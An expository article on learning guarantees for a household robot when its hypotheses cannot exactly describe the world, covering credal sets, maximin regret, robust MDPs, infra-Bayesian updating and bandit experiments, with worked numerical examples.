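The experiments also don't show that household tasks reward continual learning. Interactivity is zero by definition if the predictor stops learning, so an agent that seeks it has to keep adapting. In the proof that automata must keep adapting, an automaton has stopped learning if its internal state never changes again. Such an automaton also can't remember anything new, so the proof doesn't separate the need for continual learning from a robot's undisputed need to remember things like where it put a cup.

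### What capable learners represent

Realizability would be less of a problem if training for competence reliably produced a nearly correct model of the environment. Richens and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind, showing that anyone who can observe how a sufficiently competent agent chooses among goals can extract an approximate table of transition probabilities from its policy.

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a drawer jams with some unknown probability when the robot pulls it. The robot can aim for at most k jams in 100 pulls or for more than k, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. A competent robot picks the likelier one. If it prefers "more than k" for every k up to 29 and "at most k" for every k from 30, the drawer jams about 30% of the time. With n pulls, the number of jams typically varies by about √n, so the estimated probability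 has an error of order 1/√n. The guarantee is therefore stronger for agents that can pursue longer goals, and there is no guarantee for agents that pursue only one-step goals.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent observes them fully.
- The states are Markov, and the transition probabilities never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions.
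- For every goal in a large family of multi-step goals, the agent's chance of success is within a fixed fraction of the best possible.

Appel and Kosoy deny that the first two assumptions hold in the physical world. If the robot's home were a finite MDP that the robot could fully observe, competence would imply that it had a model of the home, though only an approximate one. The theorem does not establish what a competent agent must represent when it sees only part of a larger world.

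Accurate prediction does not guarantee that a learner has found the underlying law, either. Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. Once it could predict the planets' positions very well, they trained it further to output the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. If the network had been using Newtonian mechanics, the formula should have resembled Newton's law of gravitation. It did not, and different samples of solar systems produced different formulas. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned rules of thumb that worked for its original task but did not carry over to related ones.

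The findings are compatible, since a table of transition probabilities can be accurate without containing the law that generates them, just as Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be without reference to forces. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang et al., 2025) proves that networks can also recover the hidden variables behind their data under mild assumptions, even when the training tasks depend on those variables in complicated ways, but that this is sensitive to the network's architecture.

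The difference between a law and a rule of thumb would matter mainly when something in the robot's surroundings changed. A robot that had learned how plates slide on its kitchen tiles could predict their motion correctly for years and then misjudge every plate after the household laid a new floor.

### Success without a proof

A theorem's conclusion may still be true when its premise is false, so a robot that works does not refute the argument against realizability. MuZero's results are good evidence that useful summaries exist for board games and arcade games, and that training can find them. But we can't tell from those results how much reward a similar agent would lose in a particular home.

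Dong, Van Roy and Zhou show that a regret bound is possible even when the learner's class does not contain the true environment. Their bound holds in every environment, but a robot's designers cannot find out what it guarantees.

A long record of good performance can bound the risk of an accident whatever the robot's internal model looks like, but the standard calculation assumes that the days are independent samples from a fixed distribution, which is the first assumption on Appel and Kosoy's list. If the robot has worked for 1,000 days without a serious accident, the calculation gives 95% confidence that the chance of one is below 0.3% a day. That bound would not cover a change in the robot's surroundings, such as a child learning to walk.

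## Guarantees from hypotheses that describe only part of the environment

The designers may know a lot about the robot's gripper, but nobody can give the exact probability that a toddler will run into the robot on its next trip through the hall. The designers may be confident only that the toddler gets in the way on fewer than a third of trips. An ordinary hypothesis cannot express this partial knowledge, because it has to give every outcome a definite probability. Appel and Kosoy propose hypotheses that give definite probabilities where the designers have them and only a range of probabilities elsewhere.

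### Credal sets and the worst case

A credal set is a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions. It therefore contains every mixture of its members and includes its boundary, so it always has a worst member. For an event that either happens or doesn't, a credal set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0 to 0.3.

The worst-case expectation of a reward r under a credal set Ψ is the lowest expectation that any member gives it:

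E_Ψ[r] = min E_μ[r] over all μ in Ψ

If the robot earns 1 when the hall is clear and 0 when the toddler is in the way, and the probability that the toddler is in the way lies between 0 and 0.3, the worst-case expected reward is 0.7. This worst case equals the ordinary expectation when the credal set has one member, and the lowest possible reward when the set contains every distribution. Kosoy and Pathak note that the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule of maximising worst-case expectation from natural axioms about preferences.

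A robust model is a hypothesis that assigns each action a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over outcomes. It is true if, after every possible history, each action's real outcome probabilities lie in that action's set. These probabilities can vary within the set from one step to the next, and they can depend on everything the robot has done before. Several robust models can be true at once, since a wide interval and a narrower one inside it may both contain the real probability.

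In Appel and Kosoy's household example, fixed probabilities describe the robot's movements and its handling of objects fairly well, but only a set of distributions can describe the people. Another of their examples is a self-driving car whose sensors cover only its immediate surroundings. The chance that something new enters this area varies with the day and the district in complex ways, so the car's model can give a range for this probability.

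### Maximin regret

Suppose the robot carries a tray to the table through either the hall or the dining room. It earns 1 for a delivery through the hall, 0.8 for one through the dining room, which takes longer, and nothing if the tray falls. The gripper drops the tray on 2% of trips. The toddler never goes into the dining room but runs into the robot in the hall with some probability between 0 and 0.3.

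The dining room has an expected reward of 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.784. The hall's expected reward is between 0.98 × 0.7 = 0.686, its worst case, and 0.98. A model's maximin value is the highest worst-case expected reward of any action, which here is 0.784. Maximin regret over T trips is 0.784T minus the robot's expected total reward in the worst environment the model allows.

A robot that always goes through the dining room has no regret by this measure. This guarantee holds whatever the toddler's behaviour depends on, whether breakfast, yesterday's collision or the state of its neurons. It doesn't depend on the figure of 0.3 either, because a model that allowed any behaviour in the hall would have the same maximin value.

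The robot can also learn which of several robust models is true. Suppose its class contains a second model, in which the probability of a collision is at most 0.1. The hall's worst-case value is then 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882. Over 10,000 trips, the robot can use the hall until its total reward there falls 200 short of what 0.882 per trip would have given, and then switch to the dining room for good. If the second model is true, the chance of ever switching is below one in 2,900, and the regret against 0.882 is less than 1. If only the first model is true, the robot loses at most about 201 in the hall before it switches, so its regret against 0.784 is at most 0.02 per trip. Under Appel and Kosoy's definition of low regret for a whole class, the learner has to earn nearly the maximin value of every true model, and therefore nearly the highest of those values.

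### What still has to be true

Robust models still need the realizability assumption, because at least one model in the class must be true, but they make it easier to satisfy. An ordinary hypothesis has to get every probability exactly right, and the gripper's failure rate is surely not exactly 2% on every trip. A robust model can put the rate between 1% and 3%, which lowers the dining room's worst-case value from 0.784 to 0.776. The true rate can be well inside this range and stay there even as the gripper wears.

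A robust model also doesn't have to compute the parts of the environment that it leaves unspecified. If a laptop on the table displays lights that the robot has no time to predict, the model can allow every pattern of lights. The robot then has a true hypothesis that it can run in the time it has, as long as its reward doesn't depend on the lights.

A model that allows everything is always true, but its maximin value is the lowest possible reward, so it guarantees nothing. Designers have to choose ranges wide enough to contain the truth but narrow enough to give a useful guarantee. Data can show that a range is too narrow, for example if the toddler causes collisions on 400 of 1,000 trips, but cannot confirm that the range will hold tomorrow, when someone may leave a toy on the dining-room floor.

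The sets in a robust model also stay the same from one round to the next. If the household would lock the robot in a cupboard permanently after one broken plate, every later trip would earn nothing. No model with a positive maximin value could then be true, because its sets would have to allow for zero reward from the start.

### When the benchmark is too low

If the toddler never enters the hall, the robot would earn 0.98 per trip there, and it gives up 0.196 each time it uses the dining room instead. Its maximin regret is still zero if its class contains only the model with the range from 0 to 0.3. Adding the second model raises the benchmark, but it stays below 0.98.

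The benchmark is also why the impossibility results for regret against the best policy in hindsight don't apply to maximin regret. In the version of the 20-turn lock whose lamp colours change meaning in every episode, a robust model based on the colours has to allow for earlier mistakes that the colours don't reveal. In the worst case, then, the lock stays shut whatever the policy. A robot that never opens it therefore has no maximin regret, even though the best policy in hindsight would open it every time.

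A robot that has done better than its benchmark can also waste the surplus without breaking the guarantee. Suppose the toddler stays out of the hall for 5,000 trips and then causes a collision on 30% of trips. When the collisions start, the robot's total is 490 above the benchmark of 0.882 per trip, so the switching rule keeps it in the hall for about 3,500 more trips, although the dining room would earn more. A rule that made the robot drop a tray on purpose whenever its total was 500 above that benchmark would satisfy the same regret bounds.

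A regret bound by itself does not rule out a learner that drops trays on purpose, so it is a weak guarantee in environments that are more favourable than the models require. No sensible designer would write a rule that does this. A learner that always takes the best action under some model that still fits the data would drop trays on purpose only if dropping them were the best action under one of those models.

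A larger class of models reduces the possible waste. If the toddler is always careful, a model with a very low collision rate is true, and a robot that drops trays has regret against it. A toddler who alternates between careful and careless periods, each lasting an unpredictable number of months, is harder to deal with. The average collision rate may be low, but a fixed range has to include the rate in the worst months. The designers would need a model that tracks the toddler's habits, and nobody has shown how detailed such models must be to give strong guarantees in an ordinary home.

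### A bet against a good predictor

Worst-case reasoning has a clearer advantage when something in the environment chooses its behaviour by predicting the agent. Suppose the answers to two yes-or-no questions, A and B, are independent, and each is yes with probability 1/2. A questioner asks one of them, and the agent can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

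A Bayesian always bets if it has a single joint distribution over the two answers and the question asked, and assumes that the bet influences none of them. Whichever question is asked, either yes or no has a probability of at least 1/2, so the better bet has an expected gain of at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05.

But the questioner knows the answers and can predict the bets. If the Bayesian would bet yes on either question, the questioner can choose as follows:

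| Answer to A | Answer to B | Question asked | Result of betting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A | Wins $1.10 |
| Yes | No | B | Loses $1 |
| No | Yes | A | Loses $1 |
| No | No | A | Loses $1 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the Bayesian loses an average of $0.475 a round while expecting to gain at least $0.05. The same method works against any other pair of bets.

An agent with a credal set can include every way of choosing the question without assigning them probabilities. Every plan that involves betting then has a negative worst-case expectation. Declining has an expectation of zero, so the agent declines.

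A Bayesian could also avoid these losses by treating betting as an action with an unknown payout. It would soon notice that betting loses three times in four, and would stop. But it would have to give up the assumption that the bet doesn't influence which question comes or what its answer is. Deciding by a coin toss that the predictor can't foresee also helps, as it did with the lamp in the hall, and here it would gain $0.05 a round. The coin would not help in Appel and Kosoy's setting, because the environment can respond to the action the agent actually takes.

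An agent that always declines to bet gives up $0.05 a round if the questioner picks questions at random. To avoid this, its hypothesis class must also include a model in which the questions are random, and the agent must test that model by making some bets.

### Estimation by a prediction market

Bayes' rule cannot update the weight of a robust model directly, because the model gives an observation a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Appel and Kosoy replace the posterior with an imaginary prediction market, in which each model has a bettor whose wealth takes the place of the model's weight.

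In each round, the algorithm computes market odds, which are a single forecast of the outcomes of each action. It sets them so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. After the robot acts, the bets pay out and wealth moves between bettors. The bettor for a true model reliably profits when the forecast lies outside that model's credal set. Since no bettor can own more than the total wealth, the forecast cannot stay far outside the set for long.

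The distance from the forecast to the set is the distance to the set's nearest member. Appel and Kosoy measure it by squared Hellinger distance, which for two probabilities p and q of a delivery is

1 − √(pq) − √((1 − p)(1 − q))

Suppose a true model gives delivery through the hall a probability of at least 0.882. A forecast of 0.95 is in the set of probabilities the model allows, so its distance from the set is zero, even if the real probability is 0.89. A forecast of 0.5 has a squared distance of 0.093. For N models, the total of the expected squared distances is at most ln(2N/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 models and δ = 0.05, this bound is 10.6, so a robot that always uses the hall can forecast 0.5 on at most 113 trips. The corresponding constant for the Bayesian mixture was 6.9, so the learner needs very little extra data when models are sets of distributions instead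 of single distributions.

A forecast can be consistent with a true model and still be too optimistic. In Appel and Kosoy's example, a true model gives an action an expected reward of at least 0.7. The action always pays 0.8, but the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The model's bettor has nothing to gain, because the model allows 0.9. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever the market overestimates rewards. With 95% probability, this limits the total overestimate to about 411 over 10,000 rounds. The limit grows in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds.

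For an infinite class, the algorithm picks a finite number of models such that every model in the class is close to at least one of them, then slightly enlarges their credal sets. If any model in the original class is true, at least one of the enlarged models is true as well. For example, an ordinary Bayesian who considers only the friction coefficients 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and so on will almost certainly miss the true value. But if the true value is between 0.2 and 0.6, it must lie in one of the 40 intervals of width 0.01 that cover that range.

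### From forecasts to decisions

The second half of the method chooses actions using the decision-estimation coefficient, which Appel and Kosoy adapt from earlier work on ordinary models. In each round, the robot should either earn nearly as much as any plausible model's maximin value or gain evidence against the models with higher values.

Suppose the class contains only the two models of the hall, and the market's forecast is a delivery probability of 0.70 in the hall and a reward of 0.784 in the dining room. If the robot always takes the dining room, it never tests the model in which the hall is worth 0.882, and it may be losing 0.098 per trip. If it takes the hall with a small probability q, the expected squared distance between the forecast and that model is 0.026q. Over 10,000 trips with δ = 0.05, the estimation bound allows an average squared distance of about 0.00044 per trip, which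 0.026q exceeds once q is above about 1.7%. Under the market's forecast, exploring at that rate lowers the expected reward by about 0.0014 per trip.

The coefficient is the largest shortfall that remains when the robot chooses its probabilities in the best way. In its simplest form, it counts only models whose expected squared distance from the forecast is at most ε². Appel and Kosoy use a softer cut-off, under which a model at twice the permitted squared distance still counts by half. If β is the bound on the total squared distance and α the bound on the total overestimate, they prove that

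regret ≤ 2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T)

If the coefficient dec(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε, the first term grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors. If dec(ε) shrinks like √ε, regret can grow like T^(3/4), but the corresponding lower bound is only of order √T, so the theory doesn't determine the best possible rate. If dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no learner can keep regret below T^p for any fixed p < 1.

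### Robust MDPs

A robust MDP is an MDP in which each state and action has a credal set of distributions over the next state and reward. It is equivalent to a game in which the robot chooses the action and an opponent chooses a distribution from the set. For S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, Appel and Kosoy obtain regret of order H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. They assume that, in at least one environment the model allows, the robot's expected reward over the rest of an episode can never exceed 1.

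The proof uses models that constrain only one recommended action for each state and step. For that action, the model sets only a minimum for the expected sum of the immediate reward and a score for the next state. For the robot with a tray in the kitchen, the recommended action might be to take the dining-room route, with a minimum of 0.784. Appel and Kosoy show that every robust MDP of the kind they consider has a replacement of this form. If the original is true, so is the replacement, and low regret against the replacement implies low regret against the original.

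The best earlier bound was of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3), where one factor of H comes from a looser limit on rewards. Without that factor, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only if T exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions. With 20-step episodes, the new bound doesn't fall below the maximum possible regret until about 1.6 million episodes, or 4,400 years if each episode lasts a day. The robot also has to observe which of the S states it is in, which is the other limitation of the tabular setting. But these states can be much coarser than Markov states, since the credal sets can cover the effects of whatever the states leave out.

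The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T. Such an algorithm exists for learners that can see the opponent's choices, but a robot could use it only if it could observe the environment's hidden choices.

Most research on robust MDPs deals with a different problem, in which an agent trains in one environment and then works in another. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical formulation. The training environment is an ordinary MDP with finitely many states. The learner must prepare for every environment whose transition probabilities lie within a known distance of the training ones, so each credal set is a ball centred on the training environment.

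In that problem, a state that rarely occurs in training may be common later. A robot might meet ice once in a million simulated mornings and then work in a house with an icy doorstep. He et al. measure the mismatch by the ratio of how often a state is reached in the two environments. They give an efficient algorithm for cases where this ratio is bounded and show that learning can become exponentially hard when it is not.

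Appel and Kosoy object that this approach needs a sufficiently accurate simulation, for which realizability must hold. In their framework, the sets can have any closed convex shape, and the learner doesn't know them in advance and gets its data from the environment where the agent works. They cite one earlier study that also learned from the actual robust MDP, but in that study every set was either a single distribution or already known to the learner.

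### What a computer can learn in reasonable time

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first polynomial-time learner for a family of robust models. Each action and each outcome is a point in a ball, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that link the action to the average outcome, which can be any point in the ball that satisfies them. For example, an equation might set the average amount of tea spilled to 0.3 times the robot's speed and leave the number of interruptions unconstrained.

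The simpler algorithm repeats each action n times and averages the outcomes, so the noise falls to about 1/√n. It keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of action and average outcome found possible so far. If the ellipsoid contains no outcome for some action, the algorithm tries that action. Otherwise, it picks the action with the best worst case within the ellipsoid. This choice is optimistic, because the people in the home may be able to cause outcomes that the ellipsoid doesn't yet include.

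The algorithm enlarges the ellipsoid whenever the average outcome falls outside it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of enlargements grows only like ln n. Together they add about n to the total regret, and the remaining rounds add about T/√n. The best choice is n = T^(2/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3).

The better algorithm stops repeating an action as soon as the outcomes give enough evidence that the ellipsoid is wrong, and has regret of order √T. Over a million rounds, this reduces the leading term from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Kosoy and Pathak credit the improvement to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model that worked from their accumulated notes. No learner can do better than order √T, because the family includes ordinary linear bandits, which have that lower bound.

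The learner may never discover all the true equations. If the people in the home never do some of the things that the true hypothesis allows, the robot cannot tell that they could. This does not increase its regret, which depends only on what they actually do.

Small changes to the family make the problem NP-hard. Kosoy and Pathak prove this for three changes:

- The outcomes form a simplex, the shape made by all the probability distributions over a finite list of results.
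- The actions form a polytope, a shape with flat faces such as a cube. A cube in n dimensions has only 2n faces but 2^n corners.
- The coefficients of the outcome in the equations depend on the action.

In each case, finding the best action is hard even if the robot already knows the true hypothesis. Learning is at least as hard, because one could find the best action by running a fast learner against a simulated opponent that obeys the hypothesis and seeing which actions it chose. The first change is especially troubling, since a robot's results often come from a finite list. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where learning is hard even though finding the best action for a known hypothesis is easy.

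These are worst-case results, and a particular home might be easier. But leaving parts of the environment out of a hypothesis evidently does not, by itself, remove the computational obstacle to realizability, because even when a hypothesis is easy to state and true of the home, the best response to it can take too long to find.

### Updating a worst case

Kosoy and Appel call their wider theory of learning with such hypotheses infra-Bayesianism. It has its own update rule, because recomputing the worst case after each observation can make an agent abandon a good plan.

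Suppose the robot has two descriptions of the household and assigns no probabilities to them. The kitchen light is off on half of all evenings under the first description and off on one evening in 100 under the second. If the light is on, the robot earns 1. If it is off, the robot can go in, which earns 0.6 under the first description and 0.2 under the second, or wait, which earns 0.3 under both.

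Before the evening starts, a plan to go in has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 under the first description and 0.992 under the second, so its worst case is 0.8. A plan to wait has a worst case of 0.65, so going in is the better plan. But if the robot finds the light off and then compares only the worst remaining rewards, it gets 0.3 for waiting and 0.2 for going in, so it switches to waiting.

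The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by also recording, for each description, the probability it gave to the observation and the expected reward from what the observation has ruled out. After finding the light off, the robot still values going in at 0.8, the smaller of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 and 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.2. The second description has little influence because it gave an unlit kitchen a probability of only 0.01. If every set has a single member, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

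### Experiments with bandits

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it calls the first working agent of this kind, for problems with no states and finitely many outcomes. In a basic check, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian when its hypotheses contained no ranges.

Their main test has two levers. The first gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the second gives the same reward with probability 0.3. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the first lever also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The reported regrets are consistent with a 1% chance of this loss per pull and runs of 100 pulls.

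The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which lever pays more, but none for whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents start with a probability of risk that is either right or badly wrong. The results for the agents that always choose the lever with the highest estimated value were:

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
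|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior risk 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior risk 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior risk 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior typically pulled the trapped lever about 64 times, roughly the expected wait for the first catastrophe. Thompson sampling barely helped, with a median regret of 595.2.

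In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did far worse than the Bayesian with the right prior. Its regret of 39.6 means it pulled the lever with the lower reward on 99 of 100 pulls. Judging from the medians, the infra-Bayesian agent would do better on average than the Bayesian with a prior risk of 1% only if more than about 6% of worlds were risky. Designers who knew the risk was well below 6% would do better with the ordinary prior.

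Another test shows less than the paper's title suggests. One lever pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and the probabilities can change on every pull. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second lever, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of a payout. It had lower worst-case regret than Bayesians whose priors put all their weight on one combination of extreme probabilities. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second lever. If the first lever always paid with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.4, the infra-Bayesian agent would never switch, and its chance of a payout would stay 0.3 lower than if it chose the first lever.

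Another test used a game in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave a visible $1 behind. The agent correctly left the $1 whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%. The agent had nothing to learn, though, because it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start.

Aryal and colleagues list small hypothesis classes and the lack of multi-step decisions among their agent's limits, and say that its regret still grows linearly. They measure regret against a policy that knows the true world, so we would expect linear growth from an agent that settles for the safer lever. None of their experiments involves a robust MDP, which a household robot would need for any task where one action affects the next.
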